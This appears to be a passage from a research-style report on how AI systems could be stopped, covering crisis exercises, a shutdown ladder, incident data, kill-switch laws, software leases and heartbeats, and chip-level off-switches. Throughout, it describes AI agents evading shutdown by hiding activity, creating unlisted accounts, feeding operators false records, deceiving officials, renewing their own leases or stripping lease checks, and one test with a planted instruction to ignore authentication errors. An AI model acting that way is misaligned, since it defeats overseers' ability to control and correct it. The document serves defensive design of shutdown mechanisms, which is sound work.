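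*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, with different participants each time. Vermeer was one of the four researchers, so the two studies are not fully independent. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the others were analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council and had two hours to agree on advice for the president.

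In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through digital systems worldwide.

Uncertainty about who the attacker was caused participants the most difficulty. They considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted to deter further moves by its military. But if AI agents were responsible, participants wanted China's help in locking down networks before the agents spread further. The government could hardly do both. Hugging Face faced a smaller version of this problem in July 2026, when it stopped an intrusion by AI agents days before anyone traced them to OpenAI.

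Participants found some steps that were sensible whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. But all four groups doubted that the government could shut down robots, vehicles and industrial machines on a large scale. They wanted a list of what to unplug first, and arrangements with the companies that make and run the machines. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

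Many participants thought that an effective response to the AI agents might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence about real shutdowns, because in the scenario the agents had already spread around the world. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know in the first hours and how long they might argue without that information.

### A ladder of six responses

Colgan and colleagues studied a less extreme case, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware in the United States but its developer can't shut it down. They arranged the possible responses in a sequence that ends with the least precise and most costly one.

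| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides what it does, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its passwords and keys | Developer or cloud company | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
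| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies, exchange points and data-center operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

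In the running example with 18 clusters, the model's operator could take the first three steps without asking anyone else to switch off a building. The fourth would need all three cloud companies, and the sixth could need a different utility for each of the six regions.

If each of the six rungs for stopping a system failed 30 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, all six would fail together less than once in 1,000 attempts. But Colgan and colleagues warn that the failures are not independent, because a capable system could cause several of them, for instance by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown. A 5 percent chance that one such deception defeated every rung would raise the chance of complete failure to about 1 in 20.

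In one hypothetical example, a mid-sized company licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and feeds the company false records of its activity. The original developer can't switch the agent off because the license gives it no control over the adapted version or the hardware. Canceling the agent's passwords is not enough either, because it has created others and nobody has a complete list.

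Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could both quickly and lawfully cut off electricity to stop this agent. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order, which takes time. Officials might disregard these legal obstacles if civilization were threatened, so the obstacles matter most when an incident is serious but limited.

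The conclusion also assumes that the agent can't quickly start again elsewhere. If the agent can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, Colgan and colleagues think shutting it down is unlikely to work. A slow legal process lowers the stopping rate just as a slow technical team does.

Feldgoise and colleagues explain that a response team doesn't have to work through the ladder's levels in order, because different incidents call for different switches. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block that person's internet address or access to the model. If an agent has escaped a test environment without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to use broader switches together. They add that every level has both narrow and broad options. A data center can disconnect one chip or the whole building, so acting at the fourth level doesn't necessarily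 cut off every customer there.

### Whether distribution defeats every switch

Experts disagree about how much control people keep once an AI system is distributed. Vermeer doubts that any existing technical tool would reliably defeat an AI that had spread around the world. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. By contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues on conceptual grounds, without trials, that isolation boundaries and coordinated authority can preserve control.

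Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides imagining different systems, and both could be right about their own case. The pessimists are thinking of copies on unknown machines and a government that has run out of time, while the optimists are thinking of a system designed with boundaries and owners who can act together.

In their preliminary ratings of technical readiness, Barnett and colleagues judge data centers much easier to control than scattered personal computers. Governments could track chip shipments, inspect data centers and restrict what runs there without solving any new technical problem. Moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centers would take significant effort but no breakthrough. Controls on personal computers are much further from being ready.

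For an AI that has already reached personal computers, they suggest research on shutting down parts of the electricity grid, on electromagnetic pulses and on cyber weapons. Vermeer has since given strong reasons to doubt that the pulses would work. Barnett and colleagues also make a more modest suggestion that may be more useful. Cloud companies and online banks could check their customers' identities more strictly, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to rent machines and so slow its regrowth.

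The harder disagreement is over whether boundaries would hold against a system trying to get around them, and whether many companies would act quickly enough. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's July shutdown don't settle this, because the companies cooperated and neither case tested a model that resisted shutdown. The evidence so far suggests that large models in known data centers can be shut down reliably, but small models that anyone can run at home cannot.

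### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

In most reported incidents involving much simpler AI systems, no one stopped the system. Perez had two language models from rival companies independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. He excluded 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. No one stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80 percent.

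| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, one shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a small child, but that robot had continued its patrol after the collision.

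Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. Of the 972 systems that nobody stopped, 340 had a means of stopping them that went unused. For the other 632, people lacked either the legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) to stop them.

The pattern was reversed among agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of those 35 cases. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, too few to show much about AI services with many copies. The catalog consists mainly of deepfakes, biased decisions and other harms from information. Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one of them, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer.

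The classification also has weaknesses. The two language models agreed on whether and how a system was stopped in 80 percent of cases, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60 percent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32.

Agreement between the models didn't guarantee accuracy either, because both could make the same mistake. When Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, he changed five. He had also decided in advance to classify deepfakes spread through online platforms as a problem of missing legal authority, although nobody has a reliable technical way to screen them out. Classifying them as a technical problem instead would make the legal gap much smaller.

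The 80 percent figure is less sensitive to these choices, and deciding the doubtful cases the other way would raise it to about 86 percent. The bigger problem is that a quick, successful stop may never make the news, so the catalog probably understates how often people succeed.

### Who can order a stop now

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping an AI system. One of the seven, a California law, applies when a customer has altered an AI system so that it can no longer label its output. Only three provide a way to stop a system that is already running: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law.

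| Law | Who can order a stop | What they can order |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A developer must restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Responsible state agencies | Temporary suspension or recall after a serious incident |
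| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Several regulators | Suspension of a service in serious cases or when the provider refuses to correct a fault |

The EU's law also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but only the organization using the system can press it, not a public authority. Developers have between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on its type. An AI system that restarts within minutes could return many times before an official reads the report.

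No law in the survey covers the servers, chips or power supply that an AI system runs on. In the running example, an authority could order the operator to withdraw the model, but it would need some other legal power to make the cloud companies switch off their clusters. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to delay development or release if a model seems too dangerous, but Perez found nothing in their safety frameworks about stopping a model that is already in use.

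Regulators in other industries can act fast when they have clear powers. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, authorities in China, Europe and the United States grounded the aircraft within three days. The US regulator could do this without a court order. An AI system may be harder to shut down than an aircraft is to ground, because airlines can't copy an aircraft and regulators know who operates each one.

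Courts may also block a broad shutdown order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed, and the government then issued a second order with the same effect. If a government shut down 25 data centers because 18 of them held copies of an AI model, the owners of the other seven might raise a similar objection.

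Shutting down a system can cause harm. In 2013, firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, put out a fire in a parked locomotive and shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying air to the train's brakes. The train, loaded with crude oil, rolled down to the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez found no AI law that defines a safe state for a stopped system or the order of steps for reaching one. If a hospital or a power company relies on an AI service, someone needs to decide both before an emergency.

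### What new laws would change

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after certain kinds of incident. To argue for a kill switch, Lieu's office cites the OpenAI intrusion and three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies.

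By early October, the bill had gone no further than a House subcommittee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

In the running example, the Secretary could order the operator to close the two routers or withdraw the clusters' keys. That would work well if the operator still had control. If it had lost its accounts, the Secretary would have to turn to the three cloud companies, but Perez notes that none of the bill's measures covers servers, chips or power. The bill might also not cover the licensed agent that Colgan and colleagues describe, because the large developer has no control over it and the mid-sized company running it may be too small for the law to apply.

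The bill doesn't specify the order of the steps, although disconnecting copies first can trigger automatic replacements. It would also require developers to preserve the weights and operating records after a stop. Investigators would need these, but the developer would have to lock the weights away, as OpenAI did in July.

An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, went further in some respects. It would have required both developers and the operators of large computing clusters to be able to carry out a full shutdown. It would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

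California has since returned to the idea. Feldgoise and colleagues link to an executive order of September 18, 2026, in which Governor Gavin Newsom set out to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, and to a Senate bill and a second House bill on the subject. California's existing frontier AI law, S.B. 53, requires developers to report the most urgent incidents within 24 hours but gives no one the power to interrupt the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not grant that power either.

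Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. The objection partly applies to the Kill Switch Act, which requires developers to build the means to stop their own models but does not cover copies on someone else's machines.

Other countries may have even weaker legal powers. Perez lists the United Kingdom among the countries that had no binding AI law in July 2026, so British ministers would need to rely on a company's cooperation or on powers that Parliament created for other purposes. National orders may also have no force abroad. Canada's Supreme Court has upheld an order that made Google remove search results worldwide, but the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a separate case. If the six regions in the running example were in six countries, a government might be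 able to switch off only the three clusters in its own territory and have to ask for help with the other 15.

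## Software designs that make a distributed system stoppable

An operator can reduce the number of parties needed for a shutdown by designing every cluster to stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue. A stop order then needs to reach only whoever gives that permission.

### Leases

Engineers call this kind of permission a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed it for computers that kept local copies of files from a shared server. Before changing a file, the server needed the agreement of every machine with a copy, so one crashed machine could hold up the change indefinitely. Gray and Cheriton put a time limit on each copy, for example ten seconds, after which the machine had to check with the server before using it again. If a machine didn't answer, the server waited for that machine's lease to run out and then changed the file.

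To change a file that nearly every machine used, the server left it out of the next round of renewals and waited for the old leases to expire, so it didn't need to contact the machines individually. Short leases also added little to the server's load. Using data from a working system, Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases would put the load within 5 percent of what it would be with leases that never expired.

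Suppose the credential service in the running example issues ten-minute leases, each cluster renews its lease every two minutes, and the program that runs the model shuts down when the lease expires. At any moment, every cluster has between eight and ten minutes left. If the operator stops all renewals, the 18 clusters halt within ten minutes, plus any clock error. The operator acts once, at the credential service, instead of shutting down 18 clusters separately. A broken link or an outdated password can't keep a cluster running, because the operator doesn't have to send it a command.

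Gray and Cheriton point out that a lease fails if the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, because the holder then continues after the lease has expired on the server. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. If the lease specifies a duration instead of a time of day, the two clocks only need to run at nearly the same speed. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than two seconds a day, or about a hundredth of a second in ten minutes. Suspended machines are a bigger risk. Some computer clocks don't count the time a machine spends suspended, so a cluster suspended for an hour could resume with minutes left on its lease.

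With leases, isolating a system also stops it. If renewals travel through the two routers, removing both stops the computation within ten minutes and cuts off the users. An unlisted nineteenth cluster would also stop if it ran the operator's standard software, and the operator could notice it beforehand from its renewal requests. OpenAI might have found its overlooked model sooner with a record of such requests.

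The effect of a lease expiring depends on what the lease permits. Amazon's servers kept running after their leases expired in October 2025 because the leases only allowed the management software to change the servers. To halt an AI system, the expiry has to end the program that runs the model.

The drawback of this design is that an accidental outage of the credential service also stops everything once it has lasted eight to ten minutes. Recovery may take much longer. According to AWS, after Amazon's database came back at 2:25 a.m., the management software took until 5:28 to renew all its server leases. Engineers first had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the software.

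### How long a lease should last

A shorter lease gives a runaway system less time to do damage. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculated that a 60-second delay in withdrawing permission lets a fast AI agent make about 6,000 unauthorized requests. At the same speed, a ten-minute lease would allow about 60,000.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, tested permissions that expire much sooner on groups of AI agents. The lead agent in each group signs a brief message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds. Its sub-agents must attach a recent heartbeat to every request they make to a tool, and the tool checks the heartbeat using the lead agent's public key and the tool's own clock. The check works even if the tool cannot reach any central server.

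Deochake gave five worker agents a continuous stream of tasks and then shut down their lead agent. With ordinary one-hour credentials, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the next 45 seconds, and the credentials still had nearly an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, a worker received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but all ten attempts failed. The heartbeats cut the agents off from their tools but did not stop them from running. The tests used one small model in a closed environment.

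Permissions that expire quickly make tools more likely to refuse legitimate requests. In Deochake's simulation of a network that lost 10 percent of its messages, tools wrongly refused 1.1 percent of legitimate requests when they accepted heartbeats up to ten seconds old, but only 0.15 percent when the limit was 30 seconds. With the longer limit and a heartbeat every ten seconds, a functioning group of agents freezes after 40 seconds without receiving one. Deochake calls that unacceptable for critical work and suggests a grace period, which delays a real stop by the same amount.

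The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has published a compromise in which an agent gets five-minute credentials that it can renew only a limited number of times. The limit is useful because even an agent that nobody is monitoring eventually stops.

### Sharing the power to renew

An operator can guard against accidental outages by running several renewal services. If any one of five can renew a lease, the lease is extremely unlikely to lapse by accident, but stopping the system requires all five to withhold renewal. Requiring several services to approve each renewal makes the system easier to stop but also makes accidental outages more likely. The table assumes that each service is available 99 percent of the time and that failures are independent.

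| Approvals needed to renew, out of five | Chance that renewal is unavailable at a given moment | Services that must withhold for a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 20 million | 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 |

Requiring three approvals is a reasonable middle choice. Renewal would be unavailable for about five minutes a year, compared with three and a half days for a single service, and most of the short interruptions would end before any lease expired. If the operator orders all five services to withhold renewal and two fail to comply, the clusters still halt.

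The figures are optimistic if the five services share a weakness. A common fault that disables all of them 0.1 percent of the time would raise the chance of accidental loss about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 1,000. Amazon's three address programs had this problem in October 2025, so the five services should preferably run different software under different administrators.

### Revocation and expiry on the web

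Web certificates provide the best evidence on whether it is safer to send a stop order or let a permission run out. A certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the genuine site. Each one has an expiry date, but its issuer can revoke it earlier, for example if someone steals the site's secret key. Revocation works only if the site's owner asks for it, the issuer publishes it and the browser checks for it.

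Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that the last step, the browser's check for revocation, often failed. They tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Every desktop browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate if it couldn't find out whether the certificate had been revoked, so an attacker on the same wireless network could defeat the check by blocking it. Google's Chrome relied on a built-in list that covered 0.35 percent of revoked certificates.

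Browser makers were lenient because a strict browser would refuse to open a site whenever the issuer's status server was down, and users would blame the browser. Ten years later, *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) still describes revocation as rarely effective and notes that most browsers continue if they can't reach the status server.

Issuers can also be reluctant to revoke certificates. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, found a fault in its checks and announced it would revoke more than 3 million certificates. It eventually revoked 1.7 million, according to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021). Revoking the rest would have broken sites that hadn't yet replaced theirs. Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, so the rest expired within three months.

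In April 2025, issuers and browser makers voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a TLS certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Nobody opposed the change, though five issuers abstained. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation depends on several parties acting and often fails, whereas expiry dates and their enforcement are "incredibly reliable". DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* reports that the first reduction, to 200 days, took effect in March 2026. It adds that certificates lasting seven days or less don't need a revocation service.

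Revocation can work better than it did in 2015. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how Firefox became the first browser to check for all revocations quickly and privately. Firefox stores the complete list on the user's device, and Mozilla says the updates take about 300 kilobytes a day. This took a decade of engineering and covers one browser, while expiry needed only a date and a clock.

A lifetime of 47 days would be far too long for a dangerous AI system, but expiry is preferable for the same reason. A revocation order can't reach a cluster that has lost contact with the operator, but the cluster's lease still runs out on schedule. Revocation is still useful because it is faster, so an operator can try to stop the clusters immediately and rely on expiry for any that don't respond.

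### Fencing and quorums

Clusters that run databases have long needed a reliable way to stop their own machines. If two machines lose contact and each takes over as the main one, both may write to the same data and corrupt it. Fencing prevents this by forcing the suspect machine off before a replacement starts. Usually the cluster's software sends a command to a separate power controller, which cuts the machine's power and confirms the shutdown. Pacemaker, a widely used open-source program for managing clusters, won't start the replacement until it receives this confirmation, even if that keeps the service down.

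The report from the power controller is much better evidence of a halt than a lack of response from the machine. But Pacemaker normally fences a machine by rebooting it, because database operators want it back in service. To shut down an AI system, an operator would have to change the fencing action to power off, or the model might load again a few minutes later.

A machine can also fence itself with a watchdog, a hardware timer that resets the computer unless software restarts the countdown every few seconds. If the software restarts the countdown only while the machine holds a valid lease, the timer resets the machine after the lease expires, even if the rest of the program has frozen. Here too, the reset achieves little unless the machine finds, when it restarts, that it has no valid lease.

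A quorum is the minimum number of machines, usually more than half, that must be in contact before any of them may act. If a network fault splits five machines into groups of three and two, the three continue and the two stop. Engineers use this rule to avoid having two active groups, but it also lets operators shut down the system without disconnecting every machine.

In the running example, a majority is ten of the 18 clusters. Suppose a cluster may run only while it is in contact with at least nine others, and all contact between regions passes through the six gateways. Disconnecting three gateways leaves one group of nine clusters and three groups of three. No group has a majority, so all 18 clusters stop after three cuts. If each region is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, three or more will be down at once only about 1/50,000 of the time.

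A quorum rule works only if the required number stays fixed. Some cluster software can recalculate the majority as machines leave, which keeps a shrinking group in service until very few machines remain. Copies of an AI don't need to agree with one another to answer questions, so a quorum adds communication that the service doesn't otherwise need. An operator who already uses leases would gain little from adding a quorum among the clusters, and could apply it to the services that renew the leases instead.

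### Stopping when power or signal is lost

Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when sensors detect dangerous conditions. In a common design, an electric current holds a fuel valve open against a spring. If the power fails or someone cuts the signal wire, the spring closes the valve. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop when the current stops. A lease applies the same principle to software, with renewal in place of the current.

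At Lac-Mégantic, a train's brakes failed after firefighters shut down its engine, which shows the danger of stopping a system that other equipment needs to stay safe. Before an operator makes an AI service stop when it loses the signal that keeps it running, somebody has to check that the equipment the service controls will be safe without it.

Plants also have to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, because stopping is expensive and restarting can be dangerous. They can install three sensors and shut down when any two detect a problem. If each sensor raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time and misses a real problem 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the designs compare as follows.

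| Rule for shutting down | Unnecessary shutdown | Missed shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adding a second sensor reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while adding a third and using a majority rule reduces both. Requiring three approvals from five renewal services has the same effect. Redundancy therefore doesn't have to make a system harder to stop if designers apply it to the decision to stop as well as to the service.

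### Keeping the stop outside the system

Safety engineers usually give a plant's emergency shutdown its own sensors, wiring and controller, so that one fault can't disable both the shutdown and the normal controls. Many AI agents lack this separation. Developers typically build agents with a framework, a software library that handles the agent's steps and offers ways to pause or cancel it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks and found that none reliably stopped an agent's actions.

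Five of the six frameworks let an operator require approval before a sensitive action. In all five, if the agent had planned another action in the same step, that action went ahead while the operator was still deciding. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled. When Khan connected real language models to unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. That rate comes from tasks designed to expose the problem. On more ordinary tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time, so there was no other change to go ahead during the pause.

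Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through before it reaches the outside world. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a thousandth of a second to each change. But SoundGate can't stop an action that goes around it, so the operator has to close every other route. Like Deochake's heartbeats, it prevents actions without ending the agent's computation.

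Hardware can separate the stop mechanism from the agent more completely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design from NVIDIA in which a monitor runs outside the computer that hosts the agent. A compromised host would therefore have no direct control over the monitor. NVIDIA says the monitor can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area.

The renewal services need the same protection. An agent that could create its own administrator accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, might renew its own lease. Deochake's design has a similar weakness, because anyone who steals the lead agent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats until someone tells every tool to reject that key. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware that never reveals it, even to the host computer.

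The operator also has to change the orchestrator's instructions. If the leases expire while the orchestrator still has an order to keep 18 copies running, it will keep starting replacements that can't obtain a lease. They do no harm at first, but all 18 could return as soon as someone switches renewals back on, even just for a test. It is safer to set the number of copies to zero before withholding the leases.

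A lasting record of the decision to stop an agent also helps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends marking each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, instead of deleting its entry when its permission ends. The credential service can then refuse a suspended agent that requests credentials again after a restart, and investigators still have the agent's history.

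### Shutdown drills

The clusters renew their leases every two minutes, so the operator will quickly notice if renewal breaks. Leases expire only during a shutdown, so a fault in the expiry process could go unnoticed for years. For example, a software update might make the program log an expired lease and keep running.

A drill can reveal this. The operator withholds renewal from one cluster, checks after ten minutes that its processors are idle and whether replacements have started elsewhere, and then restores the cluster. Users are unlikely to notice the drill, because the service is redundant and loses only one cluster in 18.

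Showing that the process is highly reliable takes many drills. For a 99 percent chance of halting all 18 clusters, each cluster can fail no more than once in 1,800 attempts. To be 95 percent confident of that rate, the operator needs about 5,400 tests without a failure. This would take almost six years if every cluster were tested weekly, or ten months if every cluster were tested daily.

These tests can't reveal faults that appear only when everything stops together. Amazon's leases, for instance, were hard to restore only because a whole region needed them at once. An operator should therefore also stop the entire service occasionally, ideally before launch, when there are no customers to disrupt.

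### The danger of a single stopping point

Making a system stoppable by one decision also makes it vulnerable to a single mistake or attack. In February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up job accidentally withdrew 1,100 blocks of addresses, and an extortionist or a hostile government could do similar damage deliberately. In 2017, hackers broke into the safety controllers that could shut down a petrochemical plant, and a fault in the hackers' program triggered a shutdown.

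Browser makers raised a version of this objection to strict revocation checks, arguing that the status servers would become single points of failure and attractive targets. Liu and colleagues replied that issuers could distribute copies of the signed answers through many servers, as companies already do with popular web pages. Lease renewals are also short signed messages, so the operator can send them through many relays while only a few services can sign them. An attacker would have to overload all the relays to block renewals, or control three of the five services to misuse the signing power.

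Limiting how fast a system can be stopped gives further protection against mistakes. After the October 2025 outage, AWS said it was adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A credential service could similarly let credentials lapse in at most one region every ten minutes. But stopping all six regions would then take an hour, so somebody would need the authority to override the limit, and that override would become a new target.

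Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the system could do if nobody could stop it. Deochake argues that the system should stop by default when a rogue agent could cause irreversible harm. That seems right for an agent that writes software or moves money, where an hour's outage is mostly an inconvenience. For a model that helps run a hospital, longer leases and a tested manual backup may be safer.

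### Copies that ignore the check

These designs stop only the copies whose software still implements them. Anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, can run them with ordinary serving software that doesn't check for a lease. An AI system with full control of its own machine might also be able to remove the check, which would take only a small change to the program.

Putting the check where the copy can't alter it helps in part. A bank or a software repository can require a fresh heartbeat whatever the agent's program does, and a power controller can turn off a machine regardless of the software running on it. But the heartbeat rule has no effect on services that haven't adopted it, and a power controller can turn off only the machines connected to it. Checks built into the chips would cover more copies, but they depend on hardware manufacturers.

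Leases can make a large, legitimate service much easier to stop, and most copies of the most capable closed models run in such services. But a copy may exist outside the lease system, which limits how reliable a halt can be, just as an incomplete inventory does.

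## Stopping power held by chip makers, cloud companies and keepers of the weights

A copy that ignores its operator's lease still needs chips, a place to run them and a file of weights to load. Whoever supplies one of these may be able to stop the copy, whatever its own software does.

### An off-switch inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block would control a function the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would perform it only while the block had a usage allowance.

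1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero.
2. Each block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner sends these numbers to a licensing authority, such as a regulator.
3. The authority uses a secret key to sign a license for each number and returns the licenses.
4. Each block checks its license against a public key built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds to its allowance.
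5. Every operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops working, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

An old license can't be reused because each request contains a new random number. Petrie chose a design that stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. He suggests licenses that last for days, so that a network fault doesn't disable legitimate users' chips. A stop could therefore take days, compared with ten minutes for the software leases in the running example.

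The allowance counts operations instead of time, so there is no clock to tamper with. But a chip with enough allowance for one day at full speed could run for ten days at a tenth of that speed. Cutting the power is more effective than usual, because it resets the allowance to zero and the chip can't resume work without a new license.

With so many blocks, redundancy helps the people trying to stop the chip. If an attacker has to disable 1,000 blocks without damaging anything else, and succeeds with each one 99 percent of the time, the whole attack works about once in 23,000 attempts. This estimate assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a stolen signing key would defeat every block that accepts it. Petrie therefore recommends requiring several parties to sign together, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing several block designs on each chip.

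So far this design exists only on paper, though engineers have already built compact circuits that generate random numbers and check signatures. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of an NVIDIA H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, suspects that protection against tampering would make the blocks larger.

A firmware version, which changes the chip's built-in software instead of its circuits, could arrive sooner. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that existing chips with common security features could support it within a year, and public documents suggest that the H100 has those features. However, a physical attacker would have fewer points to defeat. Ansari also describes a RAND proposal in which a chip without a valid license slows to 1 percent of its normal performance. A model that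 usually writes 50 tokens a second would still write one every two seconds, so this would slow the system but not stop it.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware. A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one rated "needs research" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What it could add to a shutdown |
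|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies refuse or suspend customers | Ready now | Stops copies on rented machines |
| Inspectors visit data centers | Ready now | Confirms whether machines are off |
| Cloud companies verify customers' identities | Near-term | Shows who rented the machines |
| A register tracks advanced chips | Near-term | Shows who owns suitable hardware |
| Software checks a chip's location | Near-term | Narrows the search for a chip |
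| Chips prove what they are running | Needs research | Separates a dangerous model from other work |
| Chips contain an off-switch | Needs research | Stops chips in unknown places |
| An authority disables chips remotely | Needs research, and politically speculative | Stops chips after their sale |

Ansari wrote mainly about controlling the training of models. *Beyond Training* (2026) applies a similar taxonomy to models in use, which is closer to what a shutdown requires. It finds that 15 of its 20 mechanisms could build on existing commercial products, although protection against determined opponents is uneven.

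### Old chips, tampering and leverage

An off-switch built into new chips wouldn't work on chips that manufacturers have already sold. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-level controls would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also predicts a transition during which much of the world's computing capacity stays outside any such scheme.

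Petrie cites research finding that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had an off-switch from some date onward, older chips would provide only about 4 percent of the total four years later. But the number of older chips would fall only as they broke or their owners scrapped them. The chips that existed in 2025 had enough memory for about 490,000 copies of Kimi K3, and most of those chips could still be working.

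Physical attacks on chips are expensive and hard to repeat. Ansari thinks even a government laboratory could not plausibly modify thousands of chips one by one, and considers a flaw planted during design or manufacture the more serious threat. This is more reassuring for large clusters than for single copies of a model. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, but Kimi K3 can run on eight B300s, so an attacker who could not afford to modify 10,000 chips may still be able to afford enough to run one copy.

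The political objection is harder to answer with engineering. Whoever controls the licenses could shut down another country's businesses and laboratories during a trade dispute. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, often a model for proposals on AI, has no power to disable nuclear facilities remotely. One suggestion is to require several governments to approve each license. If five governments must all approve, any one of them can stop the chips. Requiring only a majority of the five would protect users from a single hostile government, but a government facing an emergency would have to persuade two others to refuse.

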